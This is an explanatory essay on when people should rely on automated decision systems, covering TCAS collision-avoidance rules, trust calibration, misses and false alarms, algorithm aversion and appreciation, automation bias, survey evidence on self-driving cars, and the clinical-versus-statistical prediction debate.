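# Whether distrust or measured performance should govern reliance on automated decision systems

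## What it means to rely on a machine appropriately

Automated decision systems choose what information a person sees, recommend what to do about it, or take the action themselves. Examples include autopilots, programs that read X-rays, and automatic emergency brakes in cars. All of them sometimes fail, so anyone who uses, buys or writes rules for one has to decide how far to rely on it. Researchers in human factors, the field that studies how people work with machines, have long observed people making two mistakes, relying on systems that perform badly and refusing to use ones that perform well.

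Airline pilots may have only seconds to decide whether to rely on a machine. Suppose an airliner is descending through cloud. The air traffic controller tells the crew to keep descending, but a cockpit device issues an instruction to climb. The device, which large airliners carry, is TCAS II (Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System), and it tracks nearby aircraft through their radio transponders. Its instruction, called a resolution advisory, is an order to climb, descend or level off. It typically comes 15 to 35 seconds before the airliner and the other aircraft would be closest, depending on altitude. The crew doesn't have time to work out which instruction is based on better information.

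The UK Civil Aviation Authority's *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* says pilots must immediately follow the collision avoidance system's advisory, even if it conflicts with the controller's instructions, and must not manoeuvre the opposite way, unless following the advisory would endanger the aircraft. Seeing another aircraft does not justify ignoring the advisory, because, as the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) notes in its wording of the same rule, that aircraft may not be the one that triggered it. The trade publication FlightGlobal explains that the system takes priority because the controller's radar updates more slowly and less accurately, particularly when an aircraft is climbing or descending fast.

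### Trust and reliance

That rule governs what pilots do, whatever they think of the device. Researchers call the behaviour reliance and the attitude trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review that many later researchers built on, defines trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person could come to harm. The agent can be a machine or another human being. Reliance means letting the system decide or act, or following its advice. Trust makes reliance more likely but does not determine it. An operator who trusts an automatic controller may not have time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. A pilot who distrusts TCAS may still follow its instruction to climb because the law requires it.

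Trustworthiness is a property of the machine, the degree to which it merits trust. Lee and See equate it with the system's capability, and they call a person's trust calibrated when it matches that capability. The match has to hold in the situation at hand. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), TCAS offers no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, and it gives no resolution advisories below about 1,000 feet above the ground. A pilot with calibrated trust expects a great deal of TCAS in cruise, at most a warning of nearby traffic when close to the ground, and no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder.

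Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's capability "overtrust" and trust that falls short of it "distrust", so distrust is a mistake by definition. In everyday speech, distrust of a machine can also be justified. The question of whether distrust should limit reliance requires the everyday sense, because the technical definition already implies an answer.

In *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2024) found no single definition of appropriate trust and noted that people often confuse it with appropriate reliance. The two can differ. In a 1994 work by Bauhs and Cooke, described in the review, information about an expert system helped users judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice.

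### Misuse and disuse

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) introduced the standard terms for errors of reliance. Misuse is relying on a system more than its performance warrants, and disuse is relying on it less than warranted.

| | The person relies on the system | The person refuses the system |
|---|---|---|
| **The system performs better than the alternative** | Appropriate use | Disuse |
| **The system performs worse than the alternative** | Misuse | Appropriate refusal |

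Lee and See give an example of each error. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left navigation to an automated system that had malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of the benefit the controllers could have provided. Lee and See concede that real reliance is more graded than the table's two columns allow. The table classifies a choice by the performance a person could expect, not by how one case turned out, so a pilot who ignores a sound advisory and comes to no harm has still made the wrong choice.

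Appropriate reliance depends on both the system and whatever would take its place, whereas calibrated trust concerns only the system. Calibrated trust therefore does not quite rule out misuse and disuse, although *The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes it as a state in which both are absent. A technician may know that a diagnostic program is right nine times in ten, and trust it exactly that much, but still misuse it by relying on it when the technician's own unaided judgement is right nineteen times in twenty. People can rely on a system inappropriately because they misjudge either the system or the alternative. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) adds that operators sometimes do not notice they have a choice.

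### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the grounds for trusting a machine into performance, process and purpose. Performance is the system's past and present reliability at the user's task. For example, the FAA estimated in its safety studies that TCAS reduces near mid-air collisions by more than 90 percent.

Process is how the system works and whether its algorithms suit the situation. TCAS divides the distance to the other aircraft by the speed at which the gap is closing to estimate the seconds left until their closest approach. If both aircraft carry TCAS II, the units coordinate over a data link so that their instructions do not conflict. A pilot who knows this can see why the system works in cloud and why it depends on the altitude the other aircraft reports.

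Purpose covers why the designers built the system and whether people are using it as intended. TCAS was originally a last resort for when air traffic control fails to keep aircraft apart. In trust between people, purpose corresponds to benevolence. When people trust a machine, the motives that matter are presumably those of the people who built it or chose to install it.

Trust tends to be robust when it has several of these supports and fragile when it has only one. Drawing on research on organisations, Lee and See also warn that efforts to win trust by proving reliability may fail if they ignore people's concerns about values. This seems right as a matter of logic as well as psychology. If an employee suspects that the company installed a monitoring program to justify dismissals, the program's accuracy figures don't address that suspicion.

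### Misses and false alarms

Measuring performance takes more than one number. A system that has to tell danger from safety can miss a danger by failing to act or warn, or raise a false alarm by acting or warning when there is none. Reducing one kind of error usually increases the other.

In *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions*, Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) use glaucoma to show how missed diagnoses trade off against false alarms. Doctors usually associate this eye disease with high pressure inside the eye. In their example, healthy eyes have pressures from 0 to 40 and diseased eyes from 10 to 50, so a reading between 10 and 40 could come from either. Wherever the doctor sets the threshold within that overlap, some diseased eyes will fall below it and some healthy eyes above it. A lower threshold catches more disease but wrongly flags more healthy eyes, and a higher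 one does the reverse. The doctor can reduce both errors at once only with better evidence, which shrinks the overlap.

Their mammography example quantifies the trade-off. A radiologist who acts whenever the probability of cancer reaches 5% catches 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly flags 20 of every 100 healthy women. Acting at 2% catches 95 and wrongly flags 50. The underlying evidence is equally accurate in both cases. Whether the lower threshold is worth using depends partly on how rare the disease is. If one woman in a hundred has cancer, the lower threshold finds 15 more cancers among 10,000 women and produces 2,970 more false alarms.

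When a danger is rare, most alarms can be false even if the warning system is accurate. In *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*, Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) point out that collisions are so infrequent that only a small share of alarms will be true, even from a system with a high detection rate and a low false alarm rate. Parasuraman and Riley name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, and say they often occur because whoever set the threshold did not consider how rare the condition is.

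The designers of TCAS faced the same trade-off. A longer warning time protects more airspace around the aircraft but can also cause more unnecessary alerts. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, manufacturers built collision avoidance systems that worked in staged encounters, but the FAA and the airlines concluded that in crowded airspace the systems would sound so many needless alarms that crews would lose trust in them.

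### Comparing expected harm

A count of errors is not enough to choose between a person and a machine, because a miss and a false alarm rarely cost the same. Sheridan and Parasuraman (2000), in *Human versus automation in responding to failures*, offer a criterion that brings the costs in. It needs the probability of each error for each candidate, the costs and benefits of wrong and right decisions, and how often the danger occurs. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected harm of one decision is:

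expected harm = *p* × *m* × (cost of a miss) + (1 − *p*) × *f* × (cost of a false alarm)

Here *p* is the probability of danger, *m* is the share of dangers that the candidate misses, and *f* is the share of safe cases in which it raises a false alarm. The candidate can be the person alone, the machine alone, or the person working with the machine. The best choice is the one with the lowest total.

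In an invented case, an industrial boiler has a dangerous fault at 20 of 1,000 checks and is sound at the other 980. A missed fault costs €50,000 on average, and a needless shutdown costs €1,000.

| Who decides | Missed faults | Needless shutdowns | Correct decisions | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator alone | 2 | 98 | 900 | €198,000 |
| Machine alone | 8 | 12 | 980 | €412,000 |
| Both, with a shutdown if either reports a fault | 1 | 105 | 894 | €155,000 |

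The machine is right 98% of the time and the operator 90%, yet the machine's errors cost more than twice as much in total because so many of them are misses, which are more expensive than needless shutdowns. With these error counts, the machine would be cheaper than the operator only if a miss cost less than about 14 times as much as a needless shutdown. The operator and machine together have the lowest accuracy in the table but also the lowest cost.

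Two cautions apply to sums of this sort. First, the poor result for the machine alone may be due to its threshold, which an engineer could change so that it reports faults on weaker evidence. Swets and colleagues recommend setting thresholds by these same costs and probabilities, so a sensible buyer would ask about the setting before rejecting the machine. Second, nobody can work out the last row from the two above it. Someone has to measure operator and machine working together, because the result depends on whether they miss the same faults and on how the operator responds to having the machine. If operators look less closely because the machine is checking too, the pair could do worse than the operator alone. Operators may also learn to ignore the machine. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, cite work by Sorkin and Woods in which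 a person with an alerting system could outperform the person alone only when the system's false alarm rate was relatively low.

The rule can also favour a machine that causes some harm itself. The FAA's studies found that TCAS will cause some near mid-air collisions, but it prevents so many others that the total falls by more than 90%.

### What distrust should count for

People go on distrusting some systems that pass this test, and there are at least three views of what their distrust should count for.

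One view is that the measured record should decide how much people rely on a machine. Swets and colleagues come close to this when they write that the roles of human and computer in each setting should follow the accumulated evidence about what works best. On this view, distrust that conflicts with a good record is a practical obstacle that training and better design should remove. A defender of this view can accept that the record does not settle everything. For example, someone still has to decide how many false alarms one detected cancer is worth, which error rates alone cannot determine.

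Another view holds that distrust can justify refusing to rely on a machine, however well it performs. A patient may decline a treatment that works, and perhaps people may likewise decline to have a machine decide about them, whatever its expected harm. They may also want more than accuracy. The philosopher Onora O'Neill, whom Mehrotra and colleagues quote in a 2023 preprint of their review, describes appropriate trust as involving "reasonable reliance on another's goodwill, competence, and reliability", and counts of misses and false alarms do not measure goodwill. Refusal based on distrust is harder to defend when other people bear the risk, as passengers do when a pilot disregards an advisory.

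Distrust can also serve as evidence. A reluctant user may have noticed a failure that the tests did not cover, have a well-founded doubt about the system's purpose, or simply remember one bad experience. Whether reliance should change depends on which of these is true, and finding out takes time. A crew with 25 seconds to act cannot investigate, so for the collision-avoidance system TCAS, the checking has to happen earlier, when regulators decide which instruction pilots must follow.

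## How people come to trust or distrust a machine

A user's distrust is evidence about a machine only if the user has learned something about that machine. Someone who has watched a device fail ten times knows more about it than someone who has only heard that such devices are dangerous. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how trust in machines rises and falls.

Many researchers use a framework that Hoff and Bashir published in 2015, which divides trust into three layers (summarised in Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026, *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*). Dispositional trust is a person's stable tendency to trust machines. Situational trust varies with circumstances such as risk and time pressure. Learned trust comes from what a person knows about the system, and changes as they see it perform.

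### Before first use

People form expectations of a machine before they use it. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) note in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* that operators can start out distrustful because of what colleagues have told them or because of bad experiences with other automation. A system's name can instead lead people to trust it too much. According to Automotive Fleet's *Survey Reveals Increasing Fear of Self-Driving Cars*, 22% of Americans expected driver-support systems with names like Autopilot and ProPILOT to drive the car without any supervision, although those systems needed an attentive driver at all times.

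People also tend to expect too much accuracy from machines. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports an experiment in which participants and a statistical model each ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. Participants who had not yet seen any forecasts expected the model to place 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model got 6 right, and people got about 2. A model will disappoint users who expect this much of it, even if it is much more accurate than they are.

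### Faults, false alarms and misses

In the late 1980s, Muir proposed that trust in machines might develop as trust between people does, starting with seeing that the other is predictable and progressing to faith in how they will behave in new situations. *Trust in Automation, Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) describes an early experiment in which operators ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and chose between automatic and manual control. Their trust depended mainly on how competent the automation seemed. Any sign of incompetence reduced it, even a fault that did not affect the plant's output.

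*Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems* (Lee and Moray, 1992) tracked operators' trust through a series of faults in a similar plant. Their trust depended on both the size of the current fault and how much they had trusted the plant just before. Trust therefore changes gradually, over more than one fault or good run. In a 1994 follow-up, Lee and Moray found that operators generally chose automatic control when they trusted it more than they trusted themselves. A change in self-confidence alone can therefore lead someone to start or stop using the same machine.

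The type of error matters as well as the number. After a false alarm, users learn that an alarm may mean nothing, so they respond more slowly to the next one or ignore it. If the system misses a fault, they learn that silence may not mean safety and spend more time checking the underlying readings. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2007), in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students who steered a simulated craft while a warning system helped them watch for faults. As expected, misses mainly made people less willing to take silence as a sign of safety. False alarms also made them less willing to do so, as well as less responsive to alarms, and hurt overall performance more than misses did.

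People may come to distrust a warning system partly because its false alarms are easier to notice than its misses. A pilot who climbs in response to a false alarm usually finds out that it was false, whereas a missed danger that causes no harm may go unnoticed. Real dangers are also rare, so a person can encounter only false alarms from a good system and learn to distrust it from real but unrepresentative experience.

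### Whether distrust spreads

A failure in one device can lower trust in others. When one unreliable component reduces trust in a whole set, psychologists call it the pull-down effect. Muir and Moray saw a limited version, in which operators who distrusted one function of a pump came to distrust another function of the same pump but went on trusting independent equipment.

The US Air Force is interested in how people come to trust machines because it wants fighter pilots to direct several drones at once. *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* (Dolan, 2024) describes an experiment in which 13 experienced fighter pilots monitored four drones in each of six scenarios in a realistic cockpit simulator. One of the drones made errors in four of the scenarios, but the pilots' trust in the reliable drones did not fall significantly. The lead researcher, Joseph Lyons,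 warned that this was one study with a small sample. Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a modest effect.

It can be rational to let distrust of one machine spread to others. If four drones run the same software, an error by one is evidence about the other three, so a pilot would be wrong to keep trusting them fully. This doesn't apply if the drones share only a hangar. The factory operators seem to have made roughly this distinction.

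Fike and colleagues cite research by de Visser, Pak and Shaw in which the loss of trust after a machine's failure did not mirror the way people had gained it, and note that an explanation or an apology may help restore trust where more good performance does not. Users may also blame a failure on passing circumstances and keep relying on the machine as before. That is sensible if a sensor was iced over for an hour but dangerous if the fault is in the design.

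### Seeing a model make mistakes

*Algorithm Aversion* contains the best-known experiments on how errors affect people's choices. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. For each of a series of real past applicants, they saw eight facts, including test scores and interview quality, and predicted the applicant's eventual percentile rank among classmates. A statistical model made predictions from the same facts.

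Dietvorst and colleagues randomly divided participants into four groups. One group made 15 practice forecasts and saw the right answer after each. Another watched the model make 15 forecasts and also saw the answers. A third group saw both their own results and the model's, and a control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten more applicants, earning a dollar for each forecast within 5 percentiles of the truth.

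Among participants who saw both the model's results and their own, the model's practice forecasts were more accurate, off by 23 percentiles on average compared with 27 for their own. Yet participants who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than those who had not.

Four more experiments brought the total to 2,367 participants. In two of them, which used the airline passenger task, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. In another, participants chose between the model and a stranger instead of themselves, and the result was the same. Across all five experiments, people who saw both sets of practice forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them had seen it outperform the human. When Dietvorst and colleagues counted only those who had seen the model do better, the drop in choosing it remained statistically significant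 in three of the four experiments that allowed the comparison.

The effect of seeing the model perform was not always large. In the biggest experiment, among people who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, 63% of those who had not seen it perform bet on it, compared with 55% of those who had.

Participants in the first experiment also estimated how often each forecaster would come within 5 percentiles. The right-hand column of this table is based on the average bonuses each choice would have earned.

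| | Estimate by people who saw no practice forecasts | Estimate by people who saw both | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Model** | 47% | 37% | 18% |
| **Participant** | 37% | 32% | 14% |

After people saw the model make errors, their estimate of its performance fell towards the true figure, though it was still about twice too high. Their trust was better calibrated in the technical sense, but their choices got worse. People who saw both the model's forecasts and their own expected the model to do slightly better than they would, yet most still bet on themselves. Across the experiments, most people who were equally confident in both forecasters picked the human, so people generally had to be clearly more confident in the model before they would use it.

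The participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, which may have been their reason for choosing the human. Over a career, that could justify staying with a person who is currently the weaker forecaster. It could not justify the choice here, because nobody received feedback to learn from during the ten paid forecasts. The stakes were also low. Choosing the model in the first experiment earned an extra 40 cents on average, and someone who would give up 40 cents for the pleasure of backing their own judgement might not risk a patient's health for it.

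### When people prefer the algorithm

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, point out that the control groups in these experiments, who had not seen the model make mistakes, chose it more often than they chose a human. The experiments therefore do not prove that people dislike algorithms in general, although readers often take them that way. Logg, Minson and Moore's own experiments studied people at that earlier stage, when they had advice but no record of errors.

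In the first, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice and then guessed again. Everyone got the same advice, 163 pounds, which was one pound below the truth. Half were told that it came from other people and half that it came from an algorithm. Both labels were honest, because the algorithm simply averaged the guesses of 415 people. Logg and colleagues measured how far each person moved towards the advice:

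weight on advice = (second guess − first guess) ÷ (advice − first guess)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from other people. Someone who first guessed 143 pounds would have moved to 152 after the algorithm's advice but only to 149 after other people's.

People also preferred algorithmic advice when forecasting the popularity of songs and when judging whom a stranger would find attractive. This preference weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Experienced national security forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result.

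Even the participants who favoured the algorithm relied on it too little. Advice from one randomly chosen adviser should generally get a weight of about 0.5, because averaging two guesses cancels some of the error in each. Advice that pools 415 guesses should get more. People can prefer a machine to other advisers and still underuse it because they overvalue their own first impression.

The two sets of experiments are compatible. Dietvorst and colleagues showed people a model's errors and asked them to hand over the whole decision, usually in place of their own judgement. Logg and colleagues mostly showed no errors and let people take as much of the advice as they liked. Keeping some control seems to matter in itself. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly.

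### What the average experiment finds

Three meta-analyses, which combine the results of many experiments, appeared in 2025. One of them, *Not all AI is created equal* by Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, pooled 440 results from 76,142 people and found an average Cohen's *d* of −0.21. The negative value means that, on average, people responded less favourably to AI.

Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual answers vary. If people rate advisers from 1 to 7 and the standard deviation is 1.5 points, a *d* of −0.21 means that AI advisers score about 0.3 points lower on average than human ones. If ratings also follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen rating of a human adviser will be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI about 56% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. An aversion of this size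 could shift a product's sales, but it is almost no help in predicting how a particular person will react.

People responded most negatively to robots and other AI with a body, and more negatively in transport and public safety than in business. Aversion shrank over the two decades of experiments and came close to zero in the most recent years. It was also smaller in more realistic studies, so part of the aversion in the literature may come from artificial set-ups. *From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) likewise found a small and decreasing reluctance, in 287 results from over 119,000 people.

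Qin and colleagues argue in *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) that people's preference for AI or humans depends on whether they think AI is more capable at the task and whether they think the task calls for attention to the individual. In 442 results from 163 studies, people preferred AI (*d* = 0.27) when they saw it as more capable and saw no need for personal treatment. If either condition failed, they preferred humans (*d* = −0.50). In the terms used above, the AI gets the higher rating about 58% of the time when both conditions hold, and the human gets it about 64% of the time when they don't.

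People tend to favour AI only when it is highly capable and they don't want personal treatment. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* reports results for all four combinations of these conditions, and people who wanted personal treatment were averse to AI even when it was highly capable (*d* = −0.43, with eight outlying results removed). Results also varied widely between studies. Even in the favourable combination, most new studies would probably fall between −0.14 and 0.67, a range that includes mild aversion. The pattern fits everyday behaviour described by Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), who note that over a billion people use Google Maps, while many prefer doctors who decide without consulting an algorithm.

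The meta-analyses measure whether people prefer humans or AI, regardless of how good the AI is, so these averages don't show how often people make a mistake. Algorithm aversion is a mistake only when the algorithm performs at least as well as the human. Qin and colleagues' first condition also concerns *perceived* capability, so where people wrongly believe that AI is more capable, their appreciation for it would lead to misuse.

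### Relying on a machine too much

Some psychologists studied people who rejected good advice, while others studied people who failed to notice that a machine had stopped working. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) gave volunteers a simplified flight simulation in which they had to steer, manage fuel and monitor engine gauges. An automatic system handled the gauges but sometimes failed to correct a fault, and the volunteer then had to step in. The system's reliability stayed constant for some volunteers and alternated between high and low for others.

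Volunteers using a system that behaved consistently caught only about a third of its failures, while those using one whose behavior changed caught about four in five. In a second experiment, the volunteers only had to watch the gauges, and the problem disappeared. This kind of complacency seems to require both a machine that behaves consistently and other work competing for the person's attention, and many cockpits and control rooms have both.

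Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, compared people with and without an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Those with the aid responded to 59% of the events it failed to flag, while those without it responded to 97% of them. When the aid recommended the wrong action, its users followed the recommendation about 65% of the time, although other gauges contradicted it and the experimenters had told them that those gauges were always right. Automation bias includes both failing to act because the machine raised no alarm and taking the wrong action because the machine recommended it.

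Training does not eliminate automation bias. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, found both forms among airline pilots in a simulator. Some pilots who had acted on a false warning later remembered seeing other signs of the fault, which the simulator had never shown. A crew's account of why it trusted a machine may therefore be unreliable evidence of what the crew checked.

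Moray and Inagaki objected in *Attention and Complacency* (2000) that a missed failure does not prove complacency. A person with three tasks cannot watch every gauge constantly. If faults are rare, even the best schedule of checks will miss some, so to prove complacency researchers would need to show that people checked less often than they should have. This seems a fair criticism of the gauge-monitoring result, since the volunteers had other work to do. It is a weaker objection to the 65% figure, because those users were about to act and could have looked at another gauge first.

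Similar problems appear with AI advice. Fike and colleagues describe an experiment in which Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) deliberately exposed people to an AI's errors. The participants' trust in the AI fell modestly, their reliance on it fell less, and they still followed its advice more than they should have.

People could see and act on errors more easily in Dietvorst and colleagues' forecasting experiments than in the flight simulations, which may explain why the results look opposite. In the forecasting experiments, people saw the correct answer beside each of the model's forecasts. In the flight simulations, they had to find the failures themselves while busy with something else, and any errors they missed could not reduce their trust. Dietvorst and colleagues expected people to be more willing to use algorithms whose errors stay out of sight. If that is right, people will tend to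 trust machines too little when mistakes are visible and too much when they are hidden, regardless of how many mistakes the machines make.

### Whether stated trust predicts reliance

Researchers often measure trust with a questionnaire, assuming that the answers predict what people will do. They did in Muir and Moray's pasteurisation plant study, where operators used the automation they said they trusted and took manual control of the rest. More recent evidence gives less support to this assumption.

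Ranes and colleagues, at a US Army laboratory, had 17 military aviators handle four aviation tasks at once in a simulator. Automation was available for every task and was right either 70% or 90% of the time. The aviators filled in one questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology and another about their trust in this particular automation. Scores on the first predicted scores on the second, but neither predicted how much the aviators used the automation.

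The type of task and the aviators' mental workload predicted their use of the automation better than trust did. They switched it on more often for tasks that changed continuously, such as tracking a target, and were more likely to accept a prompt to use it when their workload was high. Using it helped them, since a 10% increase in use went with about one extra point on the task score. With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use, but any such link was too weak to stand out beside the effects of task and workload.

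Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI advice in risky or uncertain situations and found that few had measured reliance after an error. Most had asked people about their trust or their intention to use the system. In one study, telling people that the stakes were high changed their stated trust in AI more than their actual reliance on it. A hospital whose doctors say in a survey that they distrust a diagnostic program should therefore not assume that they are ignoring it or checking its output carefully.

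### What surveys of drivers can show

What the public knows about its trust in self-driving cars comes mostly from questionnaires. The American Automobile Association (AAA) has asked US drivers for years whether they would be afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle. InsideEVs reported that in the 2025 survey, 61% said they would be afraid, 13% said they would trust the vehicle and 26% were unsure.

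| AAA survey | Share afraid |
|---|---|
| Early 2017 | about 75% |
| Late 2017 | 63% |
| Spring 2018 | 73% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

These figures come from press reports, including Automotive Fleet's *Americans Remain Wary of Self-Driving Cars* (2017), Insurance Journal's *American Drivers Grow More Afraid of Driverless Vehicles* (2018) and F&I and Showroom's *Drivers Fear Driverless Tech* (2025). Kelley Blue Book reports that the 2025 survey sampled 888 adults, with a margin of error of 4.4 points. If the 2024 sample was about as large, the fall from 66% to 61% could be due to chance. The 13-point jump between 2022 and 2023 is too big to be chance and reflects a real change in opinion.

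Most Americans who distrust driverless cars have probably never ridden in one. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 adults from February 2026, in which 5% had ridden in one and 71% said they would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable doing so. *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) puts the share of recent users at 5% even in Los Angeles County, where driverless taxis operate. People who have never used a machine have to judge it by reputation, and the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) suggests that news coverage of robotaxi crashes and traffic violations has shaped opinion.

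The Foundation's surveys are more useful than a single question about fear because they identify what worries people. For a car that could drive itself anywhere, 81% of drivers in 2025 were very or extremely concerned about malfunctions, 72% about price, 68% about hacking and 61% about data privacy. Crash figures could in principle address the concern about malfunctions, but not those about price or privacy. YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains* found 73% of people in Britain uneasy about driverless cars. A car that never crashed would worsen the greatest fear there, which was for jobs, according to *Brits lead the world in hating self-driving cars* (Jervis, 2026).

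Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. A Texas poll described in *Poll* (Ardary, 2026) found both support for the idea of self-driving vehicles and demand for stronger safety standards. Someone could hold both views and still tell AAA that they would be afraid to ride in one.

A survey like AAA's can help predict how many people will use driverless cars, and manufacturers and regulators can use the answers to its follow-up questions to decide which worries to investigate. Neither favourable nor unfavourable answers show whether the cars are reliable. In the Pew survey, 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car said they would be very or extremely comfortable in one, compared with 5% of those who had not. Riding may have reassured them, or people who were already comfortable may have been more likely to ride.

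Whether riders come to trust or distrust a self-driving car, they have seen too little to know how safe it is. Suppose one car injures someone every million miles on average and another does so ten times as often. A person who takes 20 rides of five miles each has a 99.99% chance of seeing no injury in the first car and a 99.9% chance in the second. Telling the two cars apart takes a crash record that covers millions of miles.

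## Testing whether an objection is about accuracy

If someone objects that driverless cars injure too many people, we can check the claim against crash records. Many objections to machines are vaguer. "A machine cannot judge individuals" might mean that machines are bad at predicting what a particular person will do. It might also mean that nobody should have to submit to a machine's judgement, however well it predicts. Evidence about accuracy is relevant only to the first complaint, so it helps to find out early which one a person is making.

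One way to find out is to try to turn the objection into something a study could check:

1. Restate the objection as a claim about a particular decision, worded so that it could turn out to be false.
2. Name whoever would make the decision if the machine did not.
3. Choose the outcome that matters, and something measurable that stands for it.
4. Find a comparison in which the person and the machine handled the same cases, or in which chance decided who handled which.

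If someone would still object to an automated system after a fair comparison showed it to be more accurate than the alternative, their objection is not about accuracy. It may still be a good objection, but more testing won't answer it.

*Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with parole in Pennsylvania, where a board considers many prisoners for release once they have served half of their maximum sentence. Here, an objection to formulas on grounds of accuracy would claim that officials who interview a prisoner and read the file can predict misconduct after release better than a formula can. Testing that claim means comparing the formula with the interviewers Pennsylvania actually employs, rather than with an ideal judge. In 1982 the psychologist John Carroll and colleagues reported that those interviewers' forecasts had a correlation of only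 0.06 with what released prisoners went on to do, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A formula using the type of offence, past convictions and breaches of prison rules also predicted individual behaviour poorly, but it did better than the interviewers, with a correlation of 0.22.

Whether a system passes an accuracy test can depend on which outcome the test measures. Many US health systems used a commercial program that picked patients for extra care by predicting their future medical costs as a stand-in for illness. Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2019 that Black patients were considerably sicker than white patients with the same score, because less had been spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients. The program would have passed a test of how well it predicted costs.

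Meehl argued that statistics about groups are relevant to a decision about one person, although some people deny this and conclude that no such test can answer the objection. He used a thought experiment about Russian roulette. Suppose you must play exactly once, and can choose between a revolver with one bullet in its six chambers and one with five. The odds matter even though there will be only one shot. A parole officer who finds a prisoner sincere is also relying on experience of other people, only less explicitly.

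### The debate over clinical and statistical prediction

Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota who also treated patients, started the modern debate with his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. In clinical prediction, a person weighs the facts in their head. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines them in the same way every time. The two methods differ in how they combine information, not in where it comes from, so a formula can include an interviewer's rating of a candidate.

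Meehl found about 20 studies that compared the two methods on outcomes such as success in training and return to crime. The statistical method did as well or better in every one, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*.

In 1989, Dawes, Faust and Meehl reported in *Science* that nearly 100 studies had compared human judgment with formulas, and that the formula did at least as well as the person in almost all of them. They wrote that a fair comparison should give the person and the formula the same data and test the formula on new cases, since a formula can fit the quirks of the cases used to build it and fail on others.

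One of their examples was Lewis Goldberg's research on diagnosis. Goldberg gave 29 psychologists and trainees the personality test scores of 861 psychiatric patients and asked whether each patient was psychotic or neurotic. The judges were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them was right 67% of the time. A rule that added three of the scores, subtracted two others and compared the total with a cut-off was right 70% of the time.

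Experts have not always taken such results well. Bishop and Trout, in *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, describe a formula that predicted the auction prices of mature red Bordeaux better than expert tasters did. They quote a newspaper report that described the wine trade's reaction as "somewhere between violent and hysterical".

The largest count covers 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Grove and Meehl report that 64 clearly favoured the formula, 8 clearly favoured the expert, and 64 found them about equally accurate. In the full meta-analysis, *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (2000), Grove, Zald and colleagues found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33% to 47% of studies and the expert in 6% to 16%.

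Bishop and Trout summarise this literature in a "golden rule" that formulas are at least as reliable as experts who have the same evidence, and typically more reliable. The count supports "at least as reliable", but "typically more reliable" overstates the result, since formulas did better in 64 of 136 studies, slightly under half. Where the two tie, an organisation that cares only about accuracy and cost would choose the formula, because it usually costs almost nothing per case. One that prefers human judgement for another reason may lose little accuracy by keeping it.

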